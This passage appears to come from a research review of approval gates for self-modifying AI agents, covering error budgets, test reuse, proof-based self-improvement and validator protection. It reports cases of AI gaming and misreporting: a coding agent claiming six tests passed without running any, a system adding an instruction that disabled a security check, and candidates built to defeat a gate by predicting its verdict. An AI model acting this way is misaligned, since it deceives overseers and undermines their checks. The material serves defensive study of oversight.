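The table shows specificity in three of the simulations, each averaged over 50 runs; sensitivity was almost the same. In the first simulation, the proposals drift downwards as described above. In the second, they improve for 15 steps and then alternate between getting worse and getting better. In the third, every proposal is a large improvement, and the figure is the average over the whole run, which shows the loss caused by delay.

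| Policy | Steady drift, final score | Ups and downs, final score | Large improvements, average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never change | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 0.712 | 0.790 |
| Compare with last version | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.770 |
| Compare with first version | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| BAC | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.757 |

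In the simulation with steady drift, comparing each new version with the last one let both measures fall by about 0.07, while BAC and BABR made no bad approvals. The policy that compares only against the first version did well in that simulation, but it did badly in the next one, with an average of 6.3 bad approvals in its worst window.

Comparison with the last version scored best in the second simulation because it tests at a looser level and the long declines were steep enough for it to catch. It fails mainly when losses are small and hidden by gains elsewhere, and an operator can't count on a proposer to avoid that pattern.

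When every proposal was good, approving everything worked best, and any gate only caused delay. All the policies that allowed changes finished near 0.80, but BAC took longer to get there. The delay was larger in a fourth simulation, where the manufacturer kept retraining one model on more data. Average sensitivity there was 0.825 with BAC and 0.922 with no gate, although the final scores differed by less than a percentage point.

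### When conditions change

This all assumes that past data show how a version will perform in future. Feng and colleagues tested the assumption by making performance rise and fall in cycles, with every proposal worse than the approved version on average. BAC still blocked nearly all the bad changes when the two versions rose and fell together. When they were out of step, the proposal was sometimes temporarily better, and BAC approved it at the wrong moment. Its final specificity was 0.632, compared with 0.772 for a version left unchanged. Part of that gap depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped, but BAC's average specificity over the whole run was also lower, 0.687 compared with 0.711.

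For example, if an airline agent's prompt were written for mass cancellations after a month of storms, it would do well on that month's conversations but might do worse on an ordinary month's.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this weakness. Its method uses a family of approval policies, from cautious to optimistic, instead of one policy fixed in advance. It gives more weight to the policies that have recently done well. The software may also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty δ. For the airline agent, this would mean handing the customer to a member of staff.

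The guarantee also differs in that the average loss stays at or below δ + ε, where ε is again a margin, if conditions shift by no more than a known amount at each step. With δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.02, the average loss could not exceed 0.12. Software that always declined would have a loss of 0.10, so the guarantee mainly ensures that trying out updates is not much worse than switching the software off. In simulations, the method declined more often when performance kept dropping and approved changes quickly when conditions were stable. The method needs correct answers for a fresh sample of cases at every step, but many operators find out late, or never, whether a decision was right.

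### How repeated use wears out a test set

New test cases are expensive, so developers tend to reuse one test set. A test set gives a fair estimate of a system's performance only if nothing about the system depends on it. That stops being true once the proposer uses the first result to decide which changes to keep, because some changes score well by chance on those particular cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a simulation of this problem by the statistician Freedman, who selected the variables that seemed to predict an outcome and then fitted a model to them on the same data. The model looked highly significant, though no variable had any relation to the outcome.

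One remedy is a reusable holdout, a test set that the proposer can consult only through a program called Thresholdout. The proposer first scores its candidate on data it can see freely, and Thresholdout compares that score with the candidate's score on the hidden test set. If the two are close, Thresholdout reports only that. If they differ, the candidate has overfitted, and Thresholdout returns a score with random noise added. The noise limits how much any single test case can influence the result. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than the square of that size. Both data sets must be independent samples from the population the system will serve.

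Dwork and colleagues also analyse a simpler protection, keeping the replies short. A series of k yes-or-no replies has at most 2ᵏ possible sequences, which limits the number of candidates a proposer could have reached. If the test set is large enough to be accurate for all of them, it is accurate for whichever ones the proposer submits.

This shows what a reply costs. Suppose an operator tests 20 prompt changes in turn and wants 95% confidence that all 20 measured success rates are within 5 percentage points of the true ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a sufficient number of test cases:

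n = (ln N + ln 40) ÷ 0.005

where N is the number of candidates the proposer could have reached.

| How the operator tests 20 changes | N | Test cases needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| A fresh test set for each change | 20 | 20 sets of about 1,340, or 26,700 |
| One set, with only "accept" or "reject" returned | about 1 million | about 3,500 |
| The same, but with a new set after two acceptances | 210 | about 1,800 |
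| One set, with exact scores returned | more than 10⁸⁷ | about 41,000 |

With the one-bit reply in the audit by Guo and colleagues, reusing a test therefore saves a lot compared with running fresh tests, while exact scores remove the saving. These numbers are for the worst case, in which the proposer exploits every reply as fully as possible. Most proposers would do less damage, but the operator can't tell from the scores how much less.

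*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) combines this idea with an error budget. It represents the possible candidates as a tree that branches at every decision to approve or reject. The aim is to limit the chance of any unacceptable approval along whichever path the developer takes, without knowing what the developer would have proposed on the other paths.

### A leaderboard that hides near misses

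Machine learning competitions face the same problem. Teams submit answers to a hidden test set, see their scores on a leaderboard and submit again. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes an attacker who submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that got at least half right, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers score better than chance on the leaderboard, and this apparent advantage grows with the square root of the number of submissions. In a simulation with 12,000 questions, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard, the combined answers still did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

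A proposer can follow the attacker's procedure without meaning to cheat, as an agent does when it tries random variations of a prompt and merges the ones with the best scores.

The Ladder changes one thing about the leaderboard. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old score. Small lucky gains then tell the team nothing. If k is the number of submissions and n the number of test cases, the worst-case errors grow roughly as

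- ordinary leaderboard: √(k ÷ n)
- Ladder: (log k ÷ n)^(1/3)

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by about 1.26. The Ladder guarantees only that the best displayed score is close to the true best. It gives no reliable score for the other submissions, but its guarantee is enough for a gate, which only checks whether a candidate beats the incumbent.

Hiding near misses barely changed the ranking when Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real contest on photo quality. That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack. The version they tested sets its step with a significance test that they call mainly heuristic, while the formal guarantee covers the version with a fixed step.

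The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five copies of an agent that share their results but have separate records would need about five times the data. An operator can avoid this by keeping one record for all of them.

### Lifetime error budgets for self-modifying agents

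Two recent systems apply error budgets to AI that changes itself. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the Gödel machine's proof that a rewrite is useful with statistical evidence. They set a limit, δ, on the chance that the system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement. They credit Feng and colleagues with much of the groundwork, but require each change to be strictly better than the current version instead of allowing a margin. Bio-creep therefore cannot occur if the measure stays the same and no test gives a wrong result.

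The k-th attempt gets an error level of

αₖ = δ ÷ (k(k + 1)).

With δ = 0.05, the first attempt has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The levels never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are. Failed and interrupted attempts also use up part of that 5%. An agent that resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, as some did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, would therefore make its next test harder to pass.

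One of their tests works like a bet. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks. With a stake of 25%, it multiplies the money by 1.25 when only the candidate succeeds and by 0.75 when only the incumbent does. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For the first attempt this threshold is 40 units, which takes at least 17 tasks where only the candidate succeeds. The gate can check the total at any point and stop early, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

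Wu and colleagues compared this lifetime budget with separate tests at the 5% level in two simulated settings. The best changes improved the score by 0.25 in one setting and by 0.10 in the other. They simulated 2,000 runs for each setting, and each run had 40 proposals that mixed good, useless and harmful changes.

| Result | Separate 5% tests | Lifetime budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs with any useless or harmful change accepted, both settings | 3.95% | 0.15% |
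| Good changes accepted per run, larger improvements | 5.36 | 5.03 |
| Good changes accepted per run, smaller improvements | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Total improvement per run, smaller improvements | 0.121 | 0.031 |

The budget prevented errors, but nearly all of these were acceptances of changes that had no effect. Even the separate tests accepted a harmful change in only one run out of 2,000. When the good changes were small, the budget lost three-quarters of the improvement. Part of that loss comes from the bet used, which is poor at detecting small gains. But at the tenth attempt, no test with the same 512 observations could detect an improvement of 0.10 more than 14.6% of the time.

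Confirming changes on fresh data at all can matter more than using a lifetime budget. In another simulation, the system chose settings for a numerical calculation. When it adopted every change that looked better on eight test cases, 76.5% of runs accepted a harmful one. Both the separate tests and the lifetime budget reduced this to zero, but they required about eight to nine times as much testing. With a stricter accuracy requirement, the eight-case check made no errors, so the extra testing had no benefit.

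Wu and colleagues also give a formula for how many paired test cases one simple, cautious test needs. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 5-point improvement, it needs about 8,100 cases at the first attempt and 18,200 at the hundredth, so the number grows slowly over a long series. The size of the improvement matters more, because halving it quadruples the number of cases needed. Tests better suited to the data can work with far fewer cases, though probably not with the 50 tasks on which Wang and Qi ran their prompt edits.

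Their only complete demonstration on a trained model covers two attempts, in which the system proposed new learning rates for an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws from a reserved pool of images, and the gate accepted it. The second had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but the gain disappeared on the reserved pool, so the gate kept the incumbent. Confirmation took about half a minute each time, after more than an hour of training per round, so in this case the check added little time. The result applies only to that pool of 49,968 images. Drawing new samples from it keeps the arithmetic valid but cannot show that the classifier would do equally well on other images. Some improvements from earlier experiments no longer count as certified, because the statistical bounds plotted for them were below zero.

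A lifetime budget may also end improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence available at each attempt is limited in a certain way, only a finite number of changes will be accepted, even if good proposals never run out. The proof gives no useful estimate of when acceptances would stop. Restarting the budget would allow more changes but cancel the lifetime guarantee.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds a similar gate into a larger coding agent. On 52 software tasks, the full set of mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs. These gains don't measure the effect of the gate for changes to the agent's prompts and tools, because Sengupta left it out of those runs to save time. Sengupta also leaves open whether the borrowed guarantees hold when the agent generates the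 data used to judge it.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, bring back a kind of margin, in a form that prevents bio-creep. Their rule measures two things separately: how much a change gains on tasks the agent has been failing, and how far it alters results on tasks the agent has been getting right. Let L be the first, already weighted by how often the agent fails, Z the failure rate, and D the average change, up or down, on the successful tasks. Then

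overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D.

If the airline agent fails 30% of its tasks and the rule caps D at 0.02, a change could lower its success rate by up to 0.7 × 0.02, or 1.4 percentage points. The gate accepts the change only if L exceeds that amount plus an allowance for measurement error. Every accepted change must have a positive guaranteed gain, so the gains add up over the series, but so do the chances of error at each step. The gate would probably have rejected the prompt edits that Wang and Qi tested, because those edits broke about as many tasks as they fixed.

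This caution also limits how far the agent can improve. As the agent gets better, fewer failures are left to fix, but the rule still counts the whole permitted change as a possible loss. If the score is the share of tasks solved, D can be up to 0.05, and the total measurement error is 0.02, the rule can't approve any change once the agent solves about 93% of its tasks. Cai and colleagues can raise this limit by measuring the losses each candidate actually causes, but the remaining improvements are small, and confirming them takes more and more test cases.

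## What proofs can and cannot guarantee

Statistical tests leave some chance of error with every change, and Wu and colleagues' lifetime budget kept that chance low partly by blocking good changes. A proof that a change is an improvement would leave no such chance, as long as its assumptions are true. Proofs could also make self-assessment easier to trust, because a simple program can check each step no matter who found the proof.

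### A machine that proves its rewrites useful

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the original Gödel machine, whose proofs Wu and colleagues replaced with statistical evidence. The machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary method for dealing with its environment and a proof searcher that runs alongside that method. Its proofs rely on axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. These describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that scores the machine's success over its lifetime, taking into account the computation it uses.

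The searcher tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs about them. It installs a rewrite once it has proved that

utility of rewriting now > utility of keeping the current code and searching further.

For Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the value of waiting includes every rewrite it might find later, so it will not take a small gain now if waiting is worth more. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite the machine makes is the best available choice, given its axioms and assuming they are consistent.

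This conclusion is only as reliable as the axioms. Suppose an airline agent worked this way, with the axiom that every customer who mentions cancelling wants to cancel. The agent could then validly prove that asking for confirmation wastes time, and it would remove the question. A proof checker would find no error, because the mistake is in the axiom.

The machine also misses improvements that it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine has limited time to search for proofs. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and argues that people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. This underestimates people, who regularly adopt changes based on test results.

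### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A machine that relies on proofs faces a further difficulty when its successor will rely on them too. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can prove S. If T could prove this conditional for the false statement 0 = 1, it could therefore prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove the conditional for every statement S.

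Suppose an agent takes an action only if the formal theory T proves the action safe, and it wants to install a faster version of itself with the same rule. The agent cannot foresee what the faster version will do, only that each action will have a proof of safety in T. To approve the new version, the agent has to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the new version might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that T can already prove safe, so the agent has to check the actions one by one and cannot approve them all in advance with a general proof.

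Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to a chain of agents that each approve a similar successor. An agent can approve a successor with a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But that successor's own successor must have a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but wrote that the underlying puzzles were "only partially addressed".

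The obstacle probably affects the Gödel machine as well. Schmidhuber suggests, for example, that a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher may be easy to justify. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good, and to prove in general that they will be, the machine would have to trust its own future proofs. The speed-up is easier to justify if the machine can use the time it saves for something else.

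One answer is to replace proof with probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to such reasoning. They study agents that choose the response they would have wanted to commit to in advance. An agent that plans its responses to all situations at once never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on its outward behaviour. This is because, for any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it and so does equally well.

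Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision, so the agent never has to trust a later version of itself. Their first result for an agent that decides one situation at a time also assumes, in effect, that the agent believes its decisions are good. Both results measure success by the agent's own expectations. An airline agent that wrongly considers confirmation unnecessary could satisfy the theorems and see no reason to change.

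Another answer is to keep part of the system fixed. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, asks whether the obstacle would matter much if the learning system had a "fixed meta level", a top layer that never changes. A gate outside the agent's control is one such layer. It doesn't have to approve a successor to itself, so the chain of ever weaker systems never starts.

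### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

Even a fixed gate cannot be right about every possible program. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic gate could accept every improvement and nothing else. They treat the incumbent and the candidate as programs. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. They prove in Theorem 1 that, even for this simple score, no gate can always reach a verdict and always be right.

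The proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose such a gate exists. Take an incumbent that stops and outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate that contains the gate's code and can refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists.
3. When the candidate runs, it first works out the gate's verdict on replacing the incumbent with the candidate.
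4. If the verdict is "accept", the candidate outputs 0. It scores no better than the incumbent, so the gate has made a false acceptance.
5. If the verdict is "reject", the candidate outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate has made a false rejection.

Suppose a gate must accept airline agents that always ask before cancelling and reject those that don't. An agent could run a copy of the gate on itself before each cancellation, cancel without asking if the copy accepted it, and ask first if the copy rejected it. Either verdict would be wrong, so no gate can judge every such agent correctly.

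An operator who recognised the trick would reject the candidate. That would still be an error by the theorem's standard, but it would do the airline very little harm. The theorem rules out only a gate that makes no false acceptances and no false rejections, and a gate can avoid false acceptances by rejecting everything. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a gate must err, so a gate could fail on a few contrived programs and be right about every change a developer would really submit. Engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs even though no method works for all of them.

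Using randomness doesn't get around Theorem 1. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the right verdict on every candidate with a probability of at least two-thirds. Because the gate always finishes, it can make only a finite number of coin tosses on any candidate, so another program can try every possible sequence of results and give the majority verdict. For example, if the gate accepts in six of eight equally likely sequences, the program accepts. This program would always be right, which is impossible by Theorem 1.

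Keeping the gate secret offers some protection, because a proposer without the gate's code cannot build the candidate in step 2. The candidate that defeats the gate still exists, though, and Moser and colleagues note that a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts.

### How much is new, and what the theorem leaves out

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for a gate that judges one candidate at a time is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice proved that no program can decide, for all programs, whether what they compute has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Scoring higher than a fixed incumbent is one of these undecidable properties. The new proof also constructs a specific candidate that defeats the gate, similar to how a proposer might learn to exploit its evaluator.

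Their second theorem extends the result to an easier task, in which a program doesn't have to judge every candidate but only has to pick one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues construct a list whose first candidate outputs 0 if the program picks it and 1 otherwise. All the other entries are copies of the incumbent. The program therefore picks something useless if it chooses the first candidate, and misses an improvement if it chooses anything else or nothing. Moser and colleagues also provide versions of their main proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, so an error in the logic is unlikely. It is still an open question how closely the assumptions resemble real gates.

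The theorems apply only to procedures that a program can carry out, so they do not cover a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base decisions on something outside the automatic loop. But the limit on the theorems does not show that a person judges better than a program does. A reviewer with ten minutes and a test report still has to judge behaviour that the report may not cover.

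### Higher measured scores and lower true ones

The impossibility result no longer applies if the gate only has to judge what it can measure within fixed limits. Suppose the gate considers at most 20 proposals, limits the time for generating each one, and runs each for at most 1,000 steps. It can then calculate every score and accept the first candidate that beats the incumbent. The trick from Theorem 1 fails because the gate spends up to 1,000 steps running the candidate, so a candidate that tries to run the gate first uses up its own 1,000 steps before answering and scores 0.

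With these limits, Moser and colleagues prove that the gate accepts only improvements and finds one whenever the list contains any. But "improvement" now means a higher score within 1,000 steps, so the gate cannot distinguish a correct program that is too slow from one that never finishes.

Moser and colleagues use that gap to construct a series of changes that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. In a version with ten tasks, the first program solves all ten correctly, but too slowly for the time limit. Each change makes one task fast but causes another to fail.

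| Changes accepted | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After five changes, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. This can happen even if nobody is trying to get bad changes past the gate. The same thing could happen to an airline agent if its test calls ended after two minutes and each correction made it faster at one kind of request but made it abandon another kind that it used to solve in five minutes.

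Unlike in bio-creep, the gate here detects no loss. Neither comparing each candidate with every earlier version nor setting a lifetime error budget would help, because the tests measure the fast tasks perfectly and the losses are in the slow ones. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost slow tasks. They do not establish how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

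### Two conditions for changes without end

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks a related question about an endless series of changes. At step n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change and aₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

- the sum of all δₙ is finite, which limits the total risk;
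- the sum of all aₙ is infinite, so that the gate never in effect stops accepting safe changes.

Scrivens calls the second sum "utility", but it counts safe changes whether or not they improve anything. A gate that accepted an endless series of harmless but useless edits would meet both conditions.

Scrivens argues that gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe cannot meet both conditions. Such a gate might give each change a score, accept those above a threshold, and have safe and unsafe changes whose scores overlap. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The best possible threshold then gives these results:

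| Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 38.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% |

To keep the total risk finite, the gate has to become stricter over time. Scrivens considers schedules in which δₙ shrinks at least as fast as c/nᵖ, with p greater than 1. The overlap limits how many safe changes the gate can then accept:

aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. In the bell-curve example, C can be 2.72 and β two-thirds. If δₙ = 0.1/n², then aₙ is at most about 0.59/n^(4/3), and these values add up to about 2.1. Even if a safe change arrived at every step for ever, the gate would on average accept only about two of them.

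Scrivens concedes that the result depends on the schedule and that the argument fails if δₙ shrinks more slowly, for instance as 1/(n ln² n). With that schedule, the total risk is still finite and the sum of aₙ in the bell-curve example is infinite, so a classifier meets both conditions. Scrivens considers the faster schedules the practically relevant ones, but the two conditions do not require them. The claim that classifiers cannot meet the conditions is therefore too broad.

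Scrivens's limit for a finite series is more useful. With one million changes and a total risk of 1, a classifier in the bell-curve example can accept at most about 87 safe changes. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a gate that proves safety, assuming that such a gate would accept half of all changes. The 87 also depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. If the centres of the curves were three standard deviations apart, the same formula would give about 40,000.

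More evidence can separate the curves if the overlap comes from chance variation in the tests. Averaging 50 independent rounds of tests would then move the centres about seven standard deviations apart. The gate could still accept about half of the safe changes at the millionth change, with a false-acceptance rate of one in a trillion. Scrivens's theorem excludes this solution by assuming that the overlap never falls below a fixed level. That assumption is reasonable if the tests miss something important, because repeating them would still miss it.

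### Accepting only changes close to a safe version

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts any change to the weights that is small enough to be provably safe. It starts from a version that has passed a full safety test. Let m be the margin, the distance between that version's behaviour and the nearest unsafe behaviour. Let L be a limit on how much the behaviour can change for each unit of change in the weights. The gate accepts a candidate if its weights differ from those of the tested version by less than

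r = m ÷ L.

The behaviour then changes by less than L × r = m, so it stays safe. In one example, a simulated robot came no closer than 0.326 units to an obstacle on 100 test routes, and Scrivens estimated L at 44.57. The radius r is therefore about 0.0073, and any smaller change to the controller's weights should keep the robot clear of obstacles on those routes. The gate only has to measure a distance, which takes far less computation than driving the routes again.

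Scrivens presents this as the difference between classification and verification, but the new gate also sorts changes into two groups. A classifier that used distance from the tested version as its score and r as its threshold would make the same decisions. The theorem does not apply to the new gate because the theorem assumes that any region containing a share of the safe changes also contains some unsafe ones, and there are no unsafe changes within the radius. The advantage comes from knowing m and L, and any gate could use those values if they were available.

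The phrase "unlimited improvement" also overstates what this escape allows, because the gate can accept changes indefinitely but the weights never get further than r from where they started. To go further, the operator has to run the full safety test on a new version and draw a new boundary around it, which Scrivens calls ball chaining. Each step in the chain depends on the quality of that test. The gate also does not check whether a change is useful, so it needs a second rule for that.

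Using a provable value of L can make the radius tiny. The largest robot controller in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) had 17,408 weights. Estimating L from sampled changes gave a radius of 0.024, while a provable limit on L gave 0.00003, about 770 times smaller. The method also needs a measure of distance, which exists for weights but not for a line of text, so it cannot show that the airline agent's prompt with the new instruction to confirm cancellations is close enough to the old one to approve.

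### The GPT-2 experiment

Scrivens tested the gate on GPT-2, a small 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Scrivens attached an adapter with 147,456 trainable weights, trained it for 30 steps on encyclopedia text, and then applied random changes to those weights. A change counted as unsafe if it at least doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity started at 16.3, so the margin before a change counted as unsafe was also about 16.3. This tests whether the model still works, but a model that passes could still give dangerous answers.

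All 50 changes inside the radius were safe, so Scrivens reports no false acceptances. The conditions make this weaker evidence than it sounds.

- Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five for caution, which gave 0.168. The guarantee holds only if no direction is worse than that.
- The formula gives a radius of 16.31 ÷ 0.168, or about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the size of the adapter's weights. The test therefore covered only a small region near the starting point.
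- Inside that region, perplexity rose by at most about 0.05, although L allowed a rise of about 0.43. Scrivens takes the small rise as a sign that the limit is tight, but it points to a loose limit and a test far from any danger.
- Outside the radius, 92 of 100 changes were also safe. The eight unsafe ones all lay more than about 3.8 units from the starting point. If any of them lay closer than 97, the estimate of L was too low.

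With no failures among 50 changes, the true failure rate for such random changes could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. Scrivens also reports that the gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes, or 50 of the 142 in the sample. That percentage depends on the choice to test 50 changes inside the radius and 100 outside, so it does not show how many changes from real training the gate would accept. A separate calculation from a general formula for this type of model suggests that only three or four training steps would fit inside the region for GPT-2.

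The companion experiments compare the gate with classifiers under unequal test settings. On changes of a standard size, all 18 classifiers failed Scrivens's two conditions, and the distance gate accepted nothing. The gate accepted all 500 changes only when they were about 30 times smaller, and at that size a gate that approved everything might have done as well. The classifiers' failure is also weak evidence, because most of them kept a fixed threshold, and any constant rate of false acceptance adds up to infinity over an unlimited series of changes.

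Other results show what happens when the conditions for the guarantee do not hold. In a simulated robot arm with obstacles, where Scrivens estimated L, one of five runs produced six false acceptances in 400 checks. Scrivens also applied ball chaining to the language model Qwen2.5-7B. All 42 full checks passed in a run with a ten-prompt safety test, but in another run with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 failed and the final model did not count as safe. Scrivens stresses that the gate accepted a similar share of steps in both runs, but it matters more to an operator that the ten-prompt test missed most of the problem. Scrivens wrote both papers alone, and independent researchers would need to repeat the experiments with larger changes and a provable L before anyone relied on the gate for a language model.

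### Limits for inside and outside validators

Theorem 1 applies to any automatic gate, whether the corrected system or an outside organisation runs it. An outsider with the same tests and time limit would also accept the series of changes that lowers the true score. Overlapping evidence limits any validator that has no other evidence, as in the bound that Guo and colleagues proved for tests visible to the agent. Independence helps with these limits only if the outside validator uses it to get different evidence, for example by running some tests for longer or by including customers who answer "no".

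Self-assessment is also weaker because the candidate that defeats the gate has to run the gate's code or predict its verdict, and a system that judges its own corrections already has that code. An outside validator can withhold its code and use more computing power than the candidate has. Löb's theorem also limits self-assessment more, because a system that keeps its own methods of proof cannot use them to prove that they are sound. An outsider can use a stronger proof system, but it must take that system on trust. This limit matters little for today's language-model agents, which do not choose their actions by formal proof.

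A more practical concern is who chooses the assumptions. Whoever sets the axioms, the margin or the list of test routes largely determines what a proof will show. An agent that sets them itself can build its own misunderstanding into a valid proof. An outside validator should therefore decide what the agent must prove and which assumptions it may use. The agent can then search for the proof, since a simple program can check the result.

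For the airline, the easiest proof may be about the booking software rather than the language model. An engineer could write a short program that refuses every cancellation without a recorded "yes", and prove that it does so whatever the agent's prompt contains. The proof would not show that the "yes" came from the person who made the booking.

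## Protecting the check from the system it checks

A program that blocks every cancellation without a recorded "yes" protects customers only if the airline agent cannot edit the program or record the "yes" itself. A gate for corrections needs similar protection. Every lasting change must pass through it, and the proposer must not be able to edit the validator or learn what the tests measure. The validator should not accept the proposer's account of a change as evidence, and the version it tested must be the one deployed.

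### Every lasting change passes through the gate

Developers usually build a gate around releases. When someone submits new code or weights, tests run, and the results determine whether the release goes ahead. An agent with a memory also changes between releases, because it stores notes from its conversations and reads them later. Suppose several customers thank the airline agent for cancelling quickly, and it saves the note "customers like fast cancellations, so skip the question". The prompt still contains "confirm before any cancellation", and the weights are the same. A gate that covers only prompts and weights has nothing to check, although the agent may now behave as it did before the correction.

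Pu and colleagues review evidence that stored experience alone can change an agent's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers kept a web agent's weights fixed and varied only its memories. Memories of completing harmless tasks made the agent more likely to take unsafe actions, though a validator reading them one by one would have found nothing wrong. Memories of refusals made unsafe actions rarer, but the agent also refused legitimate requests more often. In another study, agents that saved users' claims agreed with those users too readily in later sessions. An airline agent could make the same mistake if it saved a customer's claim to be entitled to free cancellation, so each note should carry a label giving its source.

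Stored skills can also interact. Pu and colleagues cite studies in which a growing skill library made the right skill harder to find, and in which skills that looked harmless individually caused harm when combined. The gate therefore has to test the whole library as the agent will use it. Deleting a bad record may not be enough, since a skill that the agent derived from it can remain.

A model can become less safe after training on data that passes a safety check. In a study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B, one round of training on harmless examples made both models comply with more harmful requests. A filter for harmful examples would have let this data through, so the check has to test the trained model.

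Feedback from tests can also lead a system to disable a check. HyperAgents is a system in which one agent rewrites both a working agent and its own method of making improvements. When researchers gave it a contaminated benchmark, it added a standing instruction that turned off a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction disappeared in a run on a benchmark that penalised the insecure code. Researchers set up many of these failures deliberately, and Pu and colleagues leave open how common they are in practice.

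Whether a change must go through the gate should therefore depend on what the change does, not on its file type. The gate should cover anything that outlasts the current task and can influence a later one. An operator can enforce this by giving the agent read-only access to its live memory and skills, and keeping new entries in a holding area until they pass the check.

Testing every note separately would take too long for an agent that writes hundreds a day. The operator could test a day's notes together, but a failure would not show which note caused it. If a single note caused the failure, the operator can find it among 256 in eight more runs by testing half of the remaining notes each time. This search can fail when the harm comes from a combination of notes.

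### The proposer cannot edit the validator or its records

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, its success rate at fixing a set of software faults rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, and the agent could not edit the procedure that chose which version to modify next.

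In a separate experiment, the agent had to correct a fault in how it used tools. When a conversation grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect invented tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. A checking function searched the log for such imitations, and it was hidden from the agent while the agent edited its code. Each version of the agent received up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks. It earned the first point for not inventing tool calls. If the log contained no invented calls, it could earn the second by using tools whenever it called the model.

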